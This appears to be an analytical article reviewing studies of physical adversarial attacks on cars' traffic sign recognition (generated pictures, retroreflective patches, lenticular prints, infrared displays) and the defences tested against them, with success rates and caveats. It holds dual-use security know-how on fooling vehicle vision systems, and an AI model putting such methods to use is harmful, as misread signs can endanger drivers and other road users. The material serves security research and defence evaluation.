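The paper contrasts its results with the 0% success rate of earlier attacks on speed limit signs in Wang's study. The comparison favours the patches, but the two studies used different cars and signs, and Wang's team tested its stickers in full sunshine. A fairer test would be to drive the same car past the same sign at night, once with stickers on it and once with patches.

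### Generated pictures on two more cars

DiffSign's generated pictures had an overall success rate of 97% on production cars. Ma and colleagues tested them on cars from two unnamed leading brands. They placed posters straight ahead of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. An observer in the back seat counted a success whenever the false sign appeared on the car's displays. After each pass, the team moved the car away from the site to make sure its memory was clear.

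Ten passes per scenario is a reasonable number, but the paper doesn't report the number of scenarios or separate results for each car. If the 97% rate came from 29 successes in 30 passes, for example, the confidence interval would run from 83% to 99%. Even the lower end is well above the best result for retroreflective patches.

Memory probably contributed to this result. If the car had ten independent chances to detect it, a picture that the car detects as a sign only 30% of the time would still appear on the display on 97% of drives. The figure is strong evidence that the pictures transfer to production software, but not that the cars misread them in nearly every frame. The paper doesn't give the speed, and a slow approach would help an appearing attack.

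The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. Ma and colleagues did not test the false stop sign on them because one car could not read stop signs. The false stop sign had been the less reliable of their two main targets outdoors, and at night it succeeded in 47.8% of frames. They argue that a car's memory would raise this to 100% of drives, but they did not drive a production car past the image at night.

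The earlier test by Sato's team provides some separate evidence for false stop signs. A Tesla Model 3 displayed a stop sign for 8 of 11 generated pictures, but the team tried each picture only once, so the test gives no reliable success rate.

### The first test on a production car

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues became the first to report fooling a production car's sign recognition. They adapted the 2018 logo attack to real speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised only those.

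The team displayed its roughly 1,500 candidate signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles to choose which ones to print. About 100 fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views where it could read the original sign. The team chose some of these by eye, printed them and put them around a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight, while the team recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network.

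About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. The team did not count an ignored sign as a successful attack, because ignoring a tampered sign is a sensible response. Tsuruoka's team would have counted it, so the 40% and the later 60% and 75% measure different things. The 40% is also a share of signs, while the later figures are shares of drives past one sign.

In this test, unlike later ones, the team covered normal urban speeds and read the system's output directly instead of watching a display. But the test involved one unnamed car, whose software is now at least seven years old, and signs that had passed two rounds of selection.

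### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Nearly all these tests recorded what the car displayed or reported, and none of the four studies measured whether a production car changed its speed. Tsuruoka and colleagues' test shows only a wrong number on a dashboard, although they write that a misread sign immediately affects how a car controls its speed. Whether a misread sign changes the car's speed depends on how the car uses the reading.

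| Wrong reading | Car that only displays signs | Car that warns about speeding | Car that controls its own speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 30 km/h sign in a former 50 km/h zone | Keeps showing 50 | No warning at 50 | May continue at 50 |
| 30 km/h read as 60 | Shows 60 | No warning at 60 | May speed up to 60 |
| False 5 km/h limit | Shows 5 | Warns at normal speed | May brake |
| Missed stop sign | Shows nothing | No effect | May drive through |
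| False stop sign | Shows a stop sign | No effect | May stop in traffic |

In the first column, a driver who has seen the real sign can ignore the display. A driver who missed it and relies on the display is worse off, particularly if the displayed limit is too high, because 60 km/h looks plausible on many roads. A car at that speed needs about four times the braking distance of one at 30 km/h. A driver is likely to notice a mistaken limit of 5 km/h, which looks absurd almost anywhere.

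The European Union's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit. Drivers must be able to override the system and switch it off. A false low limit would therefore mostly annoy the driver, although frequent false alarms give drivers a reason to turn the system off. If the system missed a limit or read it as too high, the driver would not get a warning they should have received, and would have no indication that it was missing.

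Recognition errors have the most serious consequences in cars that act on signs themselves. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system stops at stop signs and follows speed limits, according to the owner's manual cited by Tsuruoka's team. In two cases from 2021 or earlier, a Model 3 repeatedly braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and a Model X stopped for a sign flashed in an advert.

The evidence that the newer attacks make cars brake comes from simulation. A simulated car running research software stopped for the DiffSign picture in all 10 runs, but a production car might handle a doubtful detection more cautiously. Timing matters less for a false speed limit than for a false stop sign, because the limit can take effect after the car has passed the sign. Even a detection at close range could therefore change the car's speed.

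Some cars may compare the camera's reading with a map before acting on it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of this in the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands they knew had camera-based sign recognition. Tsuruoka's team cites this as showing that the 12 brands rely exclusively on cameras, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a manual can omit such a check. Wang's tests can't settle the question either, because they used temporary signs on the roof of a car park, and no map would list those.

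## Defences that fit each medium

A defence that works against one medium can be useless against another. Extra training can change how a classifier labels a logo, but it doesn't help against a lenticular print, which the classifier already labels correctly. A filter that removes infrared light has no effect on a printed advert.

### Training on altered signs

In 2018 Sitawarin and colleagues used adversarial training to retrain their classifier on both ordinary and altered signs, by minimising

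$$\alpha\,\ell(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, y)$$

Here x is a picture of a real sign, x̃ is an altered copy and y is the correct label for both. The loss ℓ grows as the classifier's output moves away from that label. The team set α to 0.5, which gives both pictures equal weight.

The team altered each copy with a quick one-step method that raises or lowers each colour value, whichever increases the loss. The optimised changes used in the attack would have been more realistic, but each took about a minute to compute, so making one altered copy of each of the 86,000 training images would have taken 60 days.

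The team then repeated its white-box attacks on the retrained classifier.

| Starting picture | Digital success before | Digital success after | Reduction | Simulated success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 54.34% | 2.53% | 95% | 2.47% |
| Logo | 85.71% | 11.42% | 87% | 7.42% |
| Blank disc (custom sign) | 29.44% | 6.67% | 77% | 5.77% |

After the retraining, logos succeeded about 4.5 times as often as altered real signs. The ratio was large mainly because the rate for real signs was so low. The gap between the two rates shrank from 31 percentage points to 9. If the rate for real signs had fallen to 0.25%, the ratio would have been 46 even with the same success rate for logos.

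The absolute number matters more to an attacker, who still had 16 working logos out of 140 to choose from. But the classifier's average confidence in the false label fell from 0.975 to 0.81, so a high confidence threshold would remove many of these logos. It would not remove the successful custom signs, which had an average confidence of 0.996.

The retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 98.5% to 96.4%, which more than doubled the error rate. All of these results come from digital tests, and the team reports no drives past printed signs with the retrained classifier.

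Adversarial training protects less well against logos because its examples all start from real signs. The classifier learns to keep the label "stop" for pictures that closely resemble a stop sign. A logo resembles none of the training pictures, and none of the 43 labels is correct for it, so the classifier never learns how to respond to one. Any protection against logos is a side effect, probably because the retrained network reacts less sharply to small changes in general.

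Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle, which they had trained with a stronger, multi-step version of the method. Attacks that started from familiar photographs produced the chosen label 22.9% of the time. The rate rose to between 44.9% and 54.9% with three other collections of photographs, and to 87.9% with random noise. But it fell to 5.1% with handwritten digits, so an unfamiliar image is not always a better starting point for an attack.

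### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Open-set recognition lets a system reject an image that fits none of its labels. One approach adds a rejector, which scores how unusual each image is and discards those that score above a threshold. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) lists three kinds of score: the classifier's uncertainty, the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and those of familiar images, and the error in another network's reconstruction of the image.

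A rejector gives the attacker a second condition to meet. The altered image must receive the target label T, and its score D must stay below the threshold τ:

$$f(x+\delta) = T \quad\text{and}\quad D(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

An attacker who knows how the rejector works can optimise an attack both to produce a false label and to avoid rejection. In the 2020 tests, such attacks succeeded around 100% of the time in most cases, even though they could change each colour value by no more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the rejector's score measures uncertainty, the two goals barely conflict, because a confident false label meets both.

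Methods for detecting tampering did no better. Sitawarin's team left open whether two of them, feature squeezing and MagNet, would catch altered logos. Sehwag's team later tested both on other unfamiliar images, using attacks adapted to each method, and neither gave much protection. Up to 97.3% of the attacks got past MagNet.

A background class worked better. Sehwag and colleagues gave their animal and vehicle classifier an eleventh label for everything else and trained it on 5,000 unfamiliar photographs. They altered these photographs adversarially during training so that the classifier also learned to reject attacks. The success rate of attacks that started from photographs in the same collection fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and the training also helped against attacks that started from collections not used in training.

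The main drawback is again lower accuracy. Before the team added the extra label, a network of this design labelled 95.1% of ordinary photographs correctly with normal training and 87.2% with adversarial training. A car maker would also have to collect background examples that look like signs, such as logos, shopfronts and adverts, because training a sign classifier on photographs of animals would do little to prepare it for them.

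Even a well-trained background class doesn't stop every attack. DiffSign's generated pictures fooled eight detectors that had all learned to treat most of a street as background. Developers could add such pictures to the background examples, but an attacker could then generate new ones using feedback from the updated detector.

### Comparing views of a lenticular print

Since training cannot correct a reading that is already right, a system needs a second view of a lenticular print from a different angle.

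The simplest way to get a second viewing angle is to use the same camera a few seconds later. Suppose a rural sign stands 5.8 metres to the side of the camera and carries a lenticular print whose picture changes with the horizontal viewing angle. That angle grows from 13 degrees at 25 metres to 30 degrees at 10 metres. With the lens that Sitawarin's team used, each picture is visible across 25 degrees. If the changeover is at a random angle, the camera has a 68% chance (17/25) of capturing it between those two distances. By 5 metres the camera would be certain to have captured it, provided the sign was still in its field of view, which it may not be.

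Two cameras on the same car differ much less in viewing angle. If they are 1.5 metres apart, their angles differ by at most 3.4 degrees at 25 metres and 8.5 degrees at 10 metres. By the same reasoning, the chance that they record different pictures is at most 14% at 25 metres and 34% at 10 metres. A second camera would be most useful right beside the driver's eyes, where it would record what the driver sees.

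Comparing frames can raise false alarms, because the label of a genuine sign can also change while the sign is small and blurred. The system should therefore compare only confident readings. A car with spatial memorization would have to check its stored reading against later ones, and it would need a rule for when they conflict. If it discarded any sign whose label changed, a lenticular print could make it ignore a sign, which would turn an altering attack into a hiding attack.

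The nearest tested method is SafeSign, a network that combines several views to repair a damaged image before it reaches the recognition model. Cao, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They trained it on pictures of signs with many generated patterns of contamination, and it learned to reconstruct the original sign by giving more weight to the most informative views.

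SafeSign raised recognition accuracy by an average of 54.8% across three models in tests with infrared light, laser beams, shadows and projected images. Car makers could add it without retraining their software. But it relies on the views showing the same sign with parts of it altered. A lenticular print shows two clean pictures of different signs, and merging them would not reveal which one the driver sees.

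### Why masking fails against retroreflective patches

Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee against patches. PatchCleanser, a leading example, masks different parts of an image and compares the classifier's labels. If the patch is no larger than the method allows for, at least one mask hides it completely. The method can guarantee the correct label if the classifier still gives that label whichever parts the masks hide.

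Tsuruoka and colleagues tested this defence on their patched signs, and accuracy on both stayed at 0%. The defence could not guarantee the label of any sign, with or without a patch. It also reduced accuracy on the unpatched stop sign from 100% to 0%, but did not affect accuracy on the unpatched speed limit sign.

The team's explanation is that a sign contains little redundant information. A classifier can recognise a cat with part of its body hidden, but a mask over one digit of a speed limit removes the information that distinguishes that limit from others. The team used PatchCleanser's default settings, so smaller masks might interfere less with the recognition of ordinary signs, but they would protect only against smaller patches.

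### Crossed polarisers on the headlamp and camera

Tsuruoka's team proposed a physical defence instead, called DPR Shield. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and light from an ordinary headlamp vibrates in every such direction. A polarising filter passes only the part of the light that vibrates along one axis. When light that is already polarised meets a second filter at an angle θ to the first, the intensity that passes is

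$$I = I_0\cos^2\theta$$

A polarising filter blocks light polarised at 90 degrees to it. In this defence, a filter on the headlamp polarises the beam. The patch returns the light with its polarisation intact, while the rest of the sign scatters it and mixes the directions of polarisation. A second filter on the camera, at 90 degrees to the first, blocks the light from the patch and passes half of the scattered light.

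The team tested it from 15 metres straight ahead, where the patches had worked every time. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Filters | Stop sign, YOLOv5 | Stop sign, classifier | 65 mph sign, YOLOv5 | 65 mph sign, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera only | 89% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Headlamp and camera, crossed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

With both filters in place, the models still recognised every unpatched sign. The defence also stopped a glass-bead patch on the stop sign. Glass-bead patches looked dark through the filters, which did no harm on red but stood out against the white background of a speed limit sign. This probably explains the remaining 25%, because a dark patch can also disrupt recognition of the number.

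### Whether prisms keep the light polarised

The explanation for DPR Shield depends on how each surface affects polarised light. *Polarimetric Light Transport Analysis for Specular Inter-reflection* (2023) supports the basic distinction that mirror-like reflection preserves polarisation and diffuse reflection removes it. That distinction may not fully describe a microprism, where light bounces off three faces that are usually uncoated.

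Murphy and Goodrow (2013), in *Polarization and far-field diffraction patterns of total internal reflection corner cubes*, calculated how a prism of this shape changes the polarisation of light. The change occurs because each internal reflection delays one component of the light wave more than the other. Light can take six paths through the prism, depending on the order in which it meets the faces, and its final polarisation depends on the path.

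Squaring and averaging the published amplitudes shows that about 40% of the returned light is polarised at right angles to the incoming light, which the crossed filter on the camera would let through. The same calculation for a plastic with a refractive index of 1.59 gives about 37%. Metal-coated prisms largely preserve the polarisation.

The next table applies these figures to ideal filters. Real filters would pass less.

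| Surface | Light left after the headlamp filter | Share of the returned light that passes the camera filter | Brightness compared with no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt, removes polarisation | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Keeps polarisation fully | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncoated prism | 50% | 40% | 20% |

By this estimate, the filters would make a prismatic patch only slightly dimmer relative to a matt sign.

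Murphy and Goodrow studied large glass prisms, so the figures may not carry over exactly to road signs. *Diffraction of transmission light through triangular apertures in array of retro-reflective micro-prisms* (2012) describes commercial road-sign sheeting as an array of much smaller prisms with the same basic shape. The centre of the returned beam keeps its original polarisation, but for a prism 0.15 mm across, this central spot would extend only about a quarter of a degree from the middle. At 15 metres, a camera more than about 7 cm from the headlamp would be outside it.

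The defence nevertheless stopped the prismatic patches on the stop signs, perhaps partly by dimming the image. A single filter on the camera, which cannot separate the patch's light from the sign's, had already cut the attack on the classifier to 4%. Two filters remove more light, which could bring an overexposed patch back within the camera's range. Repeating the test with plain grey filters that remove the same amount of light would show how much the polarisation contributes. The team mentions darkening only for glass-bead patches, as one would expect if the beads preserve polarisation better than the prisms do.

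### What the filters do to an ordinary sign

Because ordinary signs are retroreflective too, as FHWA notes, the filters should dim the sign as well as the patch.

The effect depends on the sheeting. A sign with uncoated prisms would keep about a fifth of its brightness in headlights, while one whose sheeting fully preserved polarisation would lose all its retroreflection. The red of a legal stop sign is at least 22 times as bright as a white matt surface, so losing its retroreflection and three-quarters of any scattered light would make it at least 88 times dimmer to the camera.

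The perfect recognition of unpatched signs is encouraging, but Tsuruoka's team tested only one distance and did not specify the signs' sheeting. A dim sign is hardest to read from far away, where the car most needs to detect it. The team suggests stronger headlamps to make up for the lost light, and notes that some vehicle cameras already have polarising filters to reduce glare. The headlamp filter would also halve the light available to the driver.

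The team did not test an attacker who had adapted to the filters. It warns that a weaker reflection might still be enough for an attack to succeed, and that an attacker might combine materials. The 0% result therefore applies only to patches designed for a car without the defence.

Road agencies might be able to find patches before they cause harm. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a maintenance system that estimates a sign's retroreflectivity from the strength of the returned lidar signal. A patch that returned far more light than the sign around it could appear as a bright area, even by day. However, the system was not designed for this, and its original formula was calibrated only on stop signs with the lowest grade of sheeting.

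### Blocking infrared light

An infrared filter has the clearest physical basis of these defences. The spinning display that Kühr and colleagues built emits infrared light at 860 nanometres, which a filter can block while leaving the visible picture almost unchanged. In the filter test described earlier, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifiers' average confidence in the correct sign was about 93%.

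An attacker cannot easily work around a good infrared filter, because light that passes through it would be closer to the visible range and people might see it. But the filter would also reduce the camera's infrared sensitivity, which helps it see in the dark and is instrumental in detecting lane markings, according to Zimmer and colleagues. A car maker could use separate cameras for these tasks, at extra cost. Cars already on the road would need new hardware.

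Zimmer's team also tried putting infrared-absorbing films on the signs. This would protect every car that passed, but the films made the signs considerably harder to recognise in natural light.

Software can look for infrared light in the image instead. Kühr's team wrote a program that finds overexposed areas and counts the very bright pixels around them. On their sensor, infrared light appears magenta, so an attack leaves more bright red and blue values than green ones. The program detected 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images.

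That false alarm rate may not hold in traffic. The harmless images came from the team's own test scenes, while a real street at night contains brake lights, coloured shop signs and other bright lamps. The rule also depends on the sensor and would need adjusting for a camera that records infrared as red.

Neither the filter nor the program would stop fluorescent ink, which glows in visible light.

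### Maps and road context

A map can help against every medium because it does not depend on the camera. It works best when an attack hides or alters a real sign. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even when the camera detects nothing. A retroreflective patch would achieve little on a road that the car's maker had already mapped by day, when the sign was still readable.

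False signs are harder to deal with. When the camera detects a sign that the map doesn't list, it may be an advert or a temporary speed limit at roadworks. Ignoring every unlisted sign would protect the car from adverts, but the car would also miss temporary limits.

Tsuruoka and colleagues consider map-based defences impractical because high-definition maps are expensive, cover limited areas, become outdated and cannot include temporary signs. The objections about outdated data and temporary signs apply to any map. Those about cost and coverage are less convincing for speed limits, because a car does not need centimetre-level detail to know the usual limit on a road. Stop signs need more precise data, including which approach to the junction each sign faces.

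Outdated maps would cause many more conflicts than attackers would. If one sign in a hundred has changed since the last map update, a driver who passes 50 signs a day would meet a false conflict every two days, and might never meet an attack.

Some checks need very little map data. A car could check a reading against the list of legal limits and the type of road, which would make a 5 km/h limit on a motorway suspicious. These checks fail when the false reading is plausible, as when the Nissan e-Note displayed 60 km/h instead of 30.

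Sitawarin's team noted that lidar, radar and satellite positioning cannot read a sign but may show that a reading does not fit the surroundings. They left this defence for future work. Lidar could measure an object's size and height, which would help with a picture on a T-shirt or a large billboard, but less with a flat poster of normal sign size on a pole. The strength of the lidar signal might distinguish ordinary paper from retroreflective sheeting, but this would not help if the attacker used the same material as real signs.

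None of these checks determines what the car should do when the evidence conflicts. A car that always follows the lower speed limit can be made to brake in fast traffic by a false 5 km/h sign, while one that always follows the higher limit may drive through roadworks too fast. A car with a driver can slow gently and ask the driver for confirmation, but a driverless taxi has to resolve the conflict itself or call a remote operator.
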